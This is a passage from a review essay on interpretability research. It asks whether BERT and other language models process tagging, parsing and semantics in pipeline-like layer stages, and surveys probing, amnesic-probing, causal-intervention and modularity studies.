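They therefore ranked each task's gains by size and compared the ranking with the order of the layers, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. A high value here means that the gains shrink steadily with depth. Tagging has the highest value (0.659) and relation classification the lowest (0.261), and the values still follow the pipeline's order fairly closely (r = −0.793, p = 0.02). The order therefore largely holds without averaging, but coreference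 (0.428) comes out shallower than constituents, entities and semantic roles. The values are approximate because the researchers had to read the ranks off unlabelled histograms. They conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is "at best, inconclusive" and fits equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running side by side through all the layers.

The hierarchy that Jawahar and colleagues reported depends heavily on its lowest level. Kendall's τ between a task's best layer and its level (surface, syntactic or semantic) is 0.596 for all ten tasks, but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. If each task must have its own layer, τ is 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them. A reviewer questioned whether three of the tasks labelled semantic (tense, subject number and object number) are semantic at all, and Niu and colleagues agreed. Moving those three to the syntactic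 level would strengthen the evidence for the hierarchy, because all six syntactic tasks would then peak between layers 6 and 9, and the two remaining semantic tasks at layers 9 and 12. However, two semantic tasks are too few to draw a conclusion from.

Niu and colleagues also built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each word and each layer, separately for every sentence. They ran it on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training. The correlation with the three levels was 0.503, and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The preferred layer also varied between sentences and between runs. When the task was to detect two swapped words, the standard deviation of the preferred layer across sentences was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. The preferred word was much more stable. To predict tense, for example, the probe concentrated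 on the verb at every layer. Researchers dispute whether attention weights show what matters in a network, but these results at least show that one average per task hides variation between sentences and runs.

### How the length of the examples changes the order

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the measurements of Tenney and colleagues but rejected the pipeline interpretation. They used the 12-layer BERT and all the original tasks except tagging. For each example they recorded the context length, which is the distance between the first and last words that the label concerns. When they included examples with longer contexts, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification. A task can therefore appear to be processed in later layers only because its examples have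 longer contexts.

Comparing the expected layers of dependencies and entities can be misleading if their lengths differ. Within every length range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But dependencies at least 9 words long had a higher expected layer than entities of 3 to 5 words. The invented example below shows how such a reversal can arise between whole datasets.

| Context length | Expected layer, dependencies | Expected layer, entities | Share of dependencies | Share of entities |
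|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| Medium | 4 | 5 | 20% | 15% |
| Long | 6 | 7 | 60% | 5% |

Dependencies come exactly one layer earlier than entities in each row. Weighting each row by its share of the examples gives an overall figure of 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.0 for dependencies and 0.8 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 7 = 4.3 for entities. A researcher with only these totals would conclude that BERT recognises entities before it parses, although it parses first at every length.

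The remedy is to give both tasks the same mix of lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues compute the difference between tasks 1 and 2 as

difference = Σ over c of [ E(layer | task 2, c) − E(layer | task 1, c) ] · P(c | task 1)

where c is a range of lengths, E is the expected layer within it, and P is the share of task 1's examples that fall in it. With the entities' mix, the invented figure for dependencies becomes 0.8 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 6 = 3.3, one layer below entities, as it should be. In the real data, this correction made one difference more than 50 times larger and another 86% smaller, and some pairs of tasks changed places.

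Varying the mix of context lengths for each task can produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks in BERT, less than 4% of the 5,040 conceivable ones. Some pairs of tasks keep their order whatever the mix, and many of the mixes that change the ranking are artificial. But ordinary datasets also differ in context length, so nobody can infer the order of two tasks from their totals unless the gap is large.

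### Tags at several depths

Even a single stage can be hard to assign to particular layers. De Vries and colleagues found the same rough order in Dutch, with nearly the same layer profiles for tagging and parsing on Wikipedia articles as on news, so the profiles aren't specific to one dataset. They then examined the 1,720 words (out of 11,581) that at least one of their 26 single-layer probes tagged incorrectly.

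Scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose over about six layers and then levelled off. Nouns were easy to identify early, while scores for verbs kept improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. In one sentence, the probes on multilingual BERT mistook the Dutch conjunction "maar" ("but") for an adverb only at layers 3 to 7. These are the difficult words, so they exaggerate the spread for ordinary text, where most words are easy to identify at every layer.

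Niu and colleagues found a similar spread by accident. When GridLoc predicted the depth of a sentence's parse tree, it used prepositions at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. In a classical pipeline, a single stage assigns all of these part-of-speech tags.

BERT may be unusual in how widely it spreads linguistic information across its layers. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) selected the neurons most useful for several linguistic tasks and found that they came from all the layers in BERT but from fewer layers in the other models. If so, BERT is one of the less convincing examples of neatly placed stages, even though work on BERT made the pipeline claim famous.

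### DeepSeek-V3 and two small models

The most substantial recent test involves DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni took about 2,000 short sentences and gave each one two partners. One has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, as with "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The other is a paraphrase. They then checked whether sentences with nearby vectors have partners that are also near each other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if there is no relation.

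For sentences with matching syntax, the score was above 0.7 at every layer. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly dropped only at the last layer. Qwen2-7b behaved similarly. In Gemma3-12b, the paraphrase score peaked much earlier and then dipped. Acevedo and colleagues say that this partially confirms the pipeline, which is fair, since syntax is available before meaning but doesn't belong to a stage that finishes before meaning begins.

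The design of the test explains some of the contrast. Parts of speech depend mostly on the words themselves, so matching tag sequences should look similar from the start. The paraphrases had to differ in structure and could share only a limited number of words, so they were bound to start further apart. No sentence had more than ten words, so the results don't show what happens with long-distance grammar.

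The same researchers examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9b, saved at different points in its training. The component shared by sentences with the same syntax was already large very early, while the component shared by sentences with the same meaning built up later. However, the order in which a network learns things is separate from the order of its layers, and it also depends on the input. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) followed nine levels of structure in speech models and found that syntax consistently came last in training, possibly because such models first have to learn the units of speech.

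Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on every layer of two models, each with about a billion parameters, to distinguish idioms such as "bite the bullet" from plain sentences such as "the dog is outside". In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose with depth to 97.5% between layers 12 and 16. But in Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at layer 0, at 85%, and fell almost to chance by the final layer.

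This result is a reason not to assume that all language models share one profile, but the evidence is weak. The test used only 40 sentences, so each one changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The 85% accuracy at layer 0 suggests that the probe can identify many of the idioms from word choice alone, without their meaning. The probe also received only 15 dimensions per layer, chosen for their high variance, so the fall in Gemma may partly reflect which dimensions the method kept. The distance between the average idiom and the average plain sentence in fact grew through most of that model.

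### The version of the claim that survives

Defenders of the order can point out that very different measurements broadly agree. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reviews layer-by-layer probing of transformers and finds a similar overall conclusion across the experiments. The order also holds roughly in Dutch, and when Niu and colleagues replace averages with ranks. Defenders can accept the information argument in full, because a network's later layers have limited capacity too and may well benefit when something becomes easier to extract, even if it was present all along. Coreference often links expressions that are far apart, which is part of what makes it a late stage, so correcting for context length removes some of the difference between stages that the pipeline order describes.

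This is a good defence of a coarse order, but it supports the finer order less well. Many of the studies share tasks and datasets, and therefore the same differences in length and difficulty, so their agreement is partly repetition. Also, if distance explains much of the order, BERT reproduces a progression from local to distant context. A network that builds up context step by step could show that progression without containing anything like a tagger or a parser.

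In BERT and several later models, facts that depend mainly on the word itself tend to be easy to extract from the first layers, while tasks that need more of the sentence tend to keep benefiting from deeper ones. The evidence doesn't support a fixed sequence in which constituents, dependencies, entities and semantic roles each have their own depth, because the middle of the order changes with the measure and the examples. A proper test of that sequence would compare tasks at matched context lengths, using a measure that doesn't average layer numbers. Slobodkin and colleagues matched context lengths, and Niu and colleagues used a measure that doesn't average layer numbers, but neither group did both.

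## Does the network use what a probe can read?

In a classical pipeline, the parser works from the tagger's output, so wrong tags lead to wrong parses. In a network, a probe can find information in a layer's vectors even if the later layers don't use it. Training changes a network only to reduce its errors, so information that doesn't affect those errors can stay in the vectors.

### Information that a task never needs

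Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can read information that doesn't help a network do its task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained networks on the 69,652 pairs, out of about 393,000, in which both sentences had a main verb in the past tense. Representing tense can't help a network with these pairs, because tense never varies. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on equally many ordinary pairs. They then trained probes on both sets of networks to tell past from present in new sentences. They repeated the procedure for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

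The table gives probe accuracy for one of their recurrent networks. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and still the same for both kinds of training. In an artificial version of the task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, while the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in networks with fewer units. Useless information seems to survive partly because networks have spare capacity.

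The past-tense set probably contained some exceptions, because the automatic tense labels agreed with those of the probing dataset only 89% of the time. The networks were also much simpler than BERT, and grammar does help with BERT's task of filling gaps. The experiment shows that a probe can score 80% on a property that was useless throughout training, but it doesn't show that the tags in BERT are unused.

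### Amnesic probing

The obvious next step is to take the information out and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this in five steps:

1. Run BERT on labelled text and train a linear classifier to predict, say, part-of-speech tags from the vectors of one layer. The classifier finds a direction θ for each tag, and a word's position along θ determines its score for that tag.
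2. Flatten every vector h along each of these directions: h′ = h − (θ·h / ‖θ‖²) θ.
3. Train a new classifier on the flattened vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until the classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common tag.
4. Pass the result to the rest of BERT and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Do the same after removing equally many random directions.

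For example, if h = (5, 0) and θ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, then θ·h = 3 and h′ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The score of h′ along θ is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, which gives the classifier no information, while the part of h perpendicular to θ is unchanged.

Elazar and colleagues used the 12-layer BERT, with 768-dimensional vectors, and first removed information from its last layer. In this experiment the input contained every word, so BERT only had to repeat each one, which it did correctly 94% of the time.

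| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
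| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The contrast is large for fine part-of-speech tags but much weaker for dependency labels. To remove the dependency labels, the method removed all but 30 of the 768 dimensions, and almost any removal on that scale would ruin the predictions. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels as an extra input and retrained its output layer, accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine tags but only to 73.8% for dependencies. Removing the dependency labels had evidently destroyed other information as well.

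A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did no harm. This is the clearest case in the table of information that can be decoded but is not used by the output layer, though earlier layers may already have used it.

Elazar and colleagues then hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, which lowered its accuracy to 57% before any information was removed. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags reduced this to 33%, while removing random directions reduced it to 55%. Removing dependency labels took 820 directions, more than the vectors have dimensions, so nothing was left of the vectors and the comparison with random removal was meaningless.

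In this version, removing the coarse tags cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Of 12,700 gaps that should have held a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT filled 200 with a noun or verb before the removal and 3,982 after it. A network that can no longer distinguish parts of speech should make this kind of mistake, so these errors are stronger evidence of use than a drop in accuracy alone.

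### The BERT pipeline, layer by layer

The same method can test the order of the stages. Elazar and colleagues removed a property at one layer, let the later layers run as usual, and compared the damage with the damage from random removal at the same layer.

When the input contained every word, as it did when Tenney and colleagues probed BERT, coarse part-of-speech tags mattered most at layer 11, where removing them lowered the network's accuracy by 41 percentage points. This contradicts the pipeline, in which tagging comes first. Named entities also mattered most at layer 11, with a loss of 31 points, which fits the pipeline better. A probe could read the coarse tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, so its scores did not show that the network relied on them most at layer 11.

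With the words hidden, the result was quite different. Tags mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, entities at layer 4, the start of a phrase at layers 5 and 7, and its end at layer 6. Apart from the second peak for tags, this looks like a pipeline that tags words, recognises entities and then finds phrases. That order is closer to CoreNLP's than to the one Tenney and colleagues list.

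Part of the difference between early and late layers may arise because later layers restore information removed from earlier ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse tags from one of the first seven layers, with all words present, probes on later layers recovered most of the information. They recovered much less after removal from a higher layer. Damage at layer 11 is therefore more likely to reach the output than damage at layer 3. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the loss was only 28 points at layer 12, which has no later layer to restore the information.

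The right version of the test is also debatable. Repeating a word already in the input requires no grammar, so a drop in performance there may show only that the tag directions help to identify the word. Filling a gap is the task BERT mainly learned, and in that version the early layers do matter for tagging. In both versions, the layer where a property is easiest to read is often not the layer where removing it does the most damage.

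### A more precise removal

The weak point of amnesic probing is the number of directions it removes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the original study with two methods that remove far fewer. Mean Projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of words with that label. LEACE also removes one direction per label here, and it has been proven to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the property. For fine part-of-speech tags, each of these methods removes 45 directions, whereas the original method removed 585 in the first study and 765 in the re-run.

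The table shows the share of words that BERT repeated correctly after each removal at the last layer. The figures in brackets are the results of removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, first study | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| Original method, re-run | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
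| Mean Projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the re-run with the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for both dependencies and fine tags. The contrast of 12.3% against 56.5% therefore depended on how many directions the procedure removed. The re-run alone would have provided evidence of use by the network only for coarse tags.

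The precise methods restore that evidence and strengthen it. Random removal now does almost no damage, so the losses from targeted removal are easy to interpret. These losses appear for all three properties. The evidence improves most for dependency labels, since the first study found hardly any sign that BERT uses them. When the researchers restored the correct labels, accuracy rose to about 97% in every case, which suggests that little else had been removed.

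But the effects are much smaller than they appeared in the first study. BERT still repeats 65 to 71% of words without the fine tags and around 80 to 87% without the dependency labels. Non-linear traces of the labels could remain, in which case these figures understate how much BERT relies on the labels. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not re-test phrase boundaries or named entities, partly because the data were unavailable, so the finding that BERT does not use phrase boundaries still depends on the older method. The criticism of that method applies less to this finding than to the others, because only 22 to 36 directions were removed.

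### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy

If networks rely on the syntax that probes detect, those with better probe scores might also be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, including Hewitt and Manning's tree-distance probe, and scored how well each recovered the parse trees of test sentences. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

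Probe scores did not predict BLiMP accuracy. A model that scored 10 points higher on the tree-distance probe was on average only 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Scores on a probe that predicts which word each word depends on showed no relation to accuracy. Among the 13 areas of grammar in BLiMP, only agreement between words like "themselves" and their antecedents showed a significant correlation. The researchers distrust even that correlation, because a control probe for word meaning, which should be unrelated to grammar, correlated strongly with accuracy on irregular word forms.

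A model needs the link between a verb and its subject to choose between "is" and "are", so they also checked individual sentences to see whether the probe found that link when the model chose correctly. The two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time, depending on the model.

This is strong evidence against using probe scores to rank models by their command of grammar. It is weaker evidence about whether any particular model uses its syntactic information, since the study did not change anything inside the models. A model might encode a nearly complete tree but use only one link of it, or it might use syntax in a form that these probes can't read. With 32 models, the study could also have missed a weak relation.

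### Grammatical number in BERT

Experiments on subject–verb agreement give the best evidence that networks use what a probe can read. A model that reliably continues "The boy that holds the keys" with "goes" rather than "go" must use the grammatical number of "boy".

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, removed number from the vectors of the 12-layer BERT and measured how often it still preferred the correct form of a hidden verb in sentences from Wikipedia. Removing number from the subject noun lowered this rate at layers up to 8 but not at later layers. Removing it from the position of the hidden verb lowered the rate only from about layer 9. This suggests that number passes from the noun to the verb somewhere in the first eight layers, after which BERT no longer needs it at the noun. A probe could not have shown this, because it reads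 the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer.

BERT also stores number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from a noun, or the noun directions from a masked verb, had little effect. Lasri and colleagues used the same removal method as amnesic probing, and this result guards against the main criticism of that method, which is that it damages the vectors in general. If it did, erasing the wrong directions should have done damage too.

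They then blocked attention between selected positions. Performance fell by at most about 10 percentage points when the verb's position could not attend directly to the noun, and by up to 40 when no word could. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb indirectly, through other words, unlike in a parser that records a single link between subject and verb.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, make the stronger claim that BERT's encoding of subject number determines the verb form instead of merely influencing it. They report that changing this encoding has predictable effects on the verb. They too find that information about number starts at the subject and reaches the verb by the last layer. In the middle layers, it spreads to other positions when the sentence has further clues to the subject's number, such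 as a second verb that agrees with the same subject.

### Relative clauses

A clause boundary is closer to what a parser produces than number, which is a property of single words. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT uses clause boundaries. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the gap lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". If BERT treated the gap as inside the clause, the verb should agree with "officers".

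The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave eight directions w at right angles to each other. Instead of erasing these directions, they set them to the value they wanted. If h₀ is what remains of the gap's vector h without the eight directions, and each w has length 1, the altered vectors are

inside: h⁺ = h₀ + α Σ |w·h| w

outside: h⁻ = h₀ − α Σ |w·h| w

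where α, set to 4, controls the strength of the change. Every classifier now places h⁺ inside the clause and h⁻ outside it, whatever the sentence.

In the 12-layer BERT, the false "inside" vector raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, from 8%. The correct "outside" vector lowered it by at most 2 points, but that probability was already low. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the reduction reached 16 points. Changes along random directions produced no such pattern. The intervention also had no significant effect where grammar predicts none, as in sentences without a relative clause or with two nouns of the same number. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, so BERT's representation of being inside a relative clause seems to be partly shared across types.

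These effects appeared only at layers 5 to 8, although probes could detect the clause boundaries with high accuracy at all layers. The network therefore uses this information in some layers and apparently does not use it in others. Ravfogel and colleagues are cautious about the layers where no effect appeared, because later layers may transform an altered vector in ways that hide its effect. The evidence for layers 5 to 8 is about as good as evidence for the use of a syntactic category gets, since they predicted in advance which sentences would change, in which direction, and which would not.

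### One mechanism in two languages

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced how Gemma 2B, a Google language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, copied internal activity from one run into the other, and noted which copies shifted its next-word prediction between verbs such as "has" and "have".

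Information about whether the subject is singular or plural reaches the end of the sentence mainly through one attention head in layer 13 (attention heads move information between positions). The head's output varies along a single direction, with singular subjects on one side and plural subjects on the other. A neuron in the same layer responds to this signal. A positive response raises the scores of "are" and "were", and a negative response raises the scores of "is" and "has". Several neurons in later layers work in a similar way.

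The same head has the same function in Spanish. Adding the direction found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences switched Gemma's verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting it switched them from plural to singular. Gemma's other likely predictions hardly changed. The researchers found a comparable head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the verb's number only for plural subjects.

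This is a much fuller account than any removal experiment provides, because it identifies both where the model writes the information and what reads it. But it covers only the last part of the job. The study doesn't explain how Gemma picks out the subject, which a classical system would find by parsing. The sentences also follow a fixed template, so a simpler rule than parsing might be enough.

### When an intervention finds nothing

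A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not match how the model encodes the difference. Moving a vector across that boundary might then have no effect even though the model relies on grammatical number. They judge an intervention by its completeness (whether the property changes as intended) and selectivity (whether other properties stay the same).

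Their own method works backwards from the output instead of using a probe. To turn "runs" into "run", it moves the vector in the direction that most increases the score of "run" relative to "runs". They report that it is more reliable than earlier methods in Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model. It is less convincing as a test of whether the network uses a property, since the same calculation could raise the score of any word over any other, whether or not the model represents a property that distinguishes them.

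Xun (2026) reports in *Lagged Coupling* that, in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, pushing Pythia models along a direction that a probe could read almost perfectly had no more effect than a random push. The mismatch that Khorasani and colleagues describe could explain this result, so it is weak evidence that networks don't use the information a probe can read.

### Removing words from early and late layers

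*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (September 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to revive the pipeline with interventions. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn look for "magnets", which are word vectors whose angle to the other vectors in a text predicts how long those vectors are. A magnet is repelling if vectors that point the same way as it does tend to be short, and attracting if they tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models, the repelling magnets are mostly function words such as "the". Penn also co-wrote the 2022 paper that cast doubt on the BERT pipeline, so this is a change of emphasis.

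They trained copies of BERT to tag parts of speech and to judge whether a text is positive or negative, then set the strong magnets to zero. The table shows accuracy afterwards, with the accuracy after zeroing the same number of random word vectors in brackets.

| Vectors set to zero | Tagging | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Repelling magnets, layer 1 | 6.8% (74.0%) | 61.1% (77.9%) |
| Repelling magnets, layer 3 | 42.7% (85.8%) | 81.8% (89.6%) |
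| Attracting magnets, layer 11 | 94.9% (94.9%) | 76.3% (91.0%) |
| Attracting magnets, layer 12 | 90.2% (92.9%) | 69.6% (90.4%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that early magnets matter most for syntax and late ones for meaning, which matches the order of the pipeline. The early effect on tagging is large, but setting a whole vector to zero removes all of the layer's information about that word, including its identity, so the experiment can't show that BERT was using syntactic information in particular.

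The late-layer result for tagging is weaker than it looks. If a word's vector is zero at the last layer, a tagger can do no better than a fixed guess, so accuracy could not have stayed at 90% unless the researchers deleted very few vectors. At layer 11, targeted and random deletion gave exactly the same accuracy, which suggests the researchers may have deleted none. In that case, the figures show only that the tagging model had hardly any strong attracting magnets in its late layers, not that those layers are unimportant for tagging.

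### How often researchers intervene

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information. Of the 140 that examined internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Only 19% of studies used interventions, so most of this literature is evidence about whether syntax can be decoded from a network, not whether the network uses it.

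Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that the high success rates may partly reflect a preference for publishing positive results. They also found that probes succeed about equally often across areas of grammar, while the models' own performance varies a good deal from one area to another. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' result and draws on a much wider range of work.

The evidence is also narrow. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the review, BERT and its variants for 58%, and 69% of the articles cover only English. Most of the work concerns formal grammar such as agreement, parts of speech and phrase structure. Coreference, the last stage in the order Tenney and colleagues proposed, has received very little attention of any kind. The evidence that networks use the pipeline's information is therefore strongest for the early stages, and whether they use coreference information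 is almost untested.

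## Can the stages be separated from one another?

Part of a trained network counts as a separable stage only if it is as easy to replace as CoreNLP's parser, so it must also pass on its result in a stable form. The early image layers that Yosinski and colleagues transplanted came fairly close, although the researchers had to train new layers on top of them. Clean replacement is harder still in transformers, the design behind BERT and most current language models, because of how they pass on their results.

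### The residual stream

A transformer layer doesn't replace a word's vector with a new one. It adds something to the vector it receives:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector that enters layer i, and cᵢ is the layer's contribution, which it computes from the vectors of this word and others. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the word's initial vector and all the contributions so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream.

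Suppose a word starts as (1, 0), layer 1 adds (0, 2) and layer 2 adds (1, −1). Layer 3 receives the sum, (2, 1). If its weights pick out the second coordinate, it gets 1, which is 2 from layer 1 plus −1 from layer 2. So layer 3 has direct access to layer 1's result, but layer 2 has already changed it. Elhage and colleagues show how to calculate the strength of the direct link between any two layers by multiplying the output weights of the earlier one by the input weights of the later one.

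The residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, and the sum alone doesn't show which layer contributed what. Its coordinates also have no fixed meaning, since one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to share a coordinate system, and a "parsing layer" from one would probably not work in the other without some translation. The stream also has too few dimensions to give each neuron its own direction. Halfway through a 50-layer model, according to Elhage and colleagues, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so their results have to share directions.

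Training can still set up something like a private interface. *Talking Heads* reports that language models write some features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them. But other layers can write to the same directions, and neighbouring layers often interfere with each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine of the angle between the contributions of successive layers, which is 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. If two contributions have equal length, the second then cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

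In some transformers, a layer partly cancels what the previous layer added. This pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and grew stronger later, so it comes from learning and not just from the architecture. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that each layer adds possible features and the next one removes some of them. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the effect, so not all transformers have it. Where it does occur, a layer's output is unlikely to be the finished product of a stage, because part of it lasts for only one layer.

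### Do the weights form clusters?

Modules might nevertheless show up in a network's connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a graph in which stronger weights are stronger links. An algorithm divided the neurons into 12 groups, and the researchers scored the division by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σₖ (strength of links leaving group k) / (total link strength of the neurons in group k)

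A lower n-cut means the groups are better separated. For example, a network might have two groups of two neurons, with a link of strength 4 inside each group and links with a combined strength of 1 between the groups. Each group's total is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, because the inner link counts once for each of its two neurons. The n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22. If the links between the groups had a combined strength of 8, the n-cut would be 8/16 + 8/16 = 1.

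Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six large image classifiers trained on ImageNet were more clustered than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. The results for smaller networks depended on the training method. Medium-sized networks, trained on a simpler set of photographs, usually passed this test only if training combined dropout, which randomly disables neurons, with pruning, which removes weak connections. The clusters are faint in absolute terms. An earlier paper on the same method, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

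The researchers also built a task suited to a division of labour. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Compared with their shuffled copies, networks trained on this task were more clustered than networks that saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it, but they were not more clustered when measured by n-cut alone. The structure of a task can therefore have a small effect on the weights. The measure also doesn't show what any cluster does.

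### Finding the weights for a subtask

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead chose a subtask first and then looked for the weights that perform it. They trained a network, froze it, and learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, training the mask so that the network does the subtask well with as few weights as possible. Inverting the mask deletes those weights and keeps the rest. If the subtask has its own module, the remaining network should fail at the subtask and still do everything else.

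Networks that learned both addition and multiplication used partly separate weights for the two, especially in the middle layers. With the mask for addition applied, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. So networks specialise to some extent. The next experiment tested whether they also reuse what they have learned. A network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, each modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. The table gives results for a recurrent network.

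| Weights kept | a + b correct | c + d correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All others | 2% | 100% |
| Those needed for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All others | 99% | 2% |

Judged by removal, the network is almost perfectly modular, since either sum can be removed without harming the other. But it learned addition twice, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. Its weights are grouped by where the numbers enter and leave, not by the operation. A transformer has some reuse built in, because each layer applies the same weights to every word, but a skill learned in one layer isn't automatically available in another.

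Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained the networks on all kinds of commands, then learned masks from examples that included "jump" on its own and every rule for combining commands, but no combinations with "jump". The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, although the full networks had mastered them. If the full networks had contained a general module for "twice", the masks would have kept it, and it should have worked for "jump" too.

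*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) reports more favourable results for tasks that combine two checks. In one task, a network sees four images of two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network has to pick the odd one out. It could learn "inside" and "touching" separately, or only the combination. The researchers trained a mask to identify the weights used for one check, deleted those weights, and tested the remaining network on images that required one check or the other.

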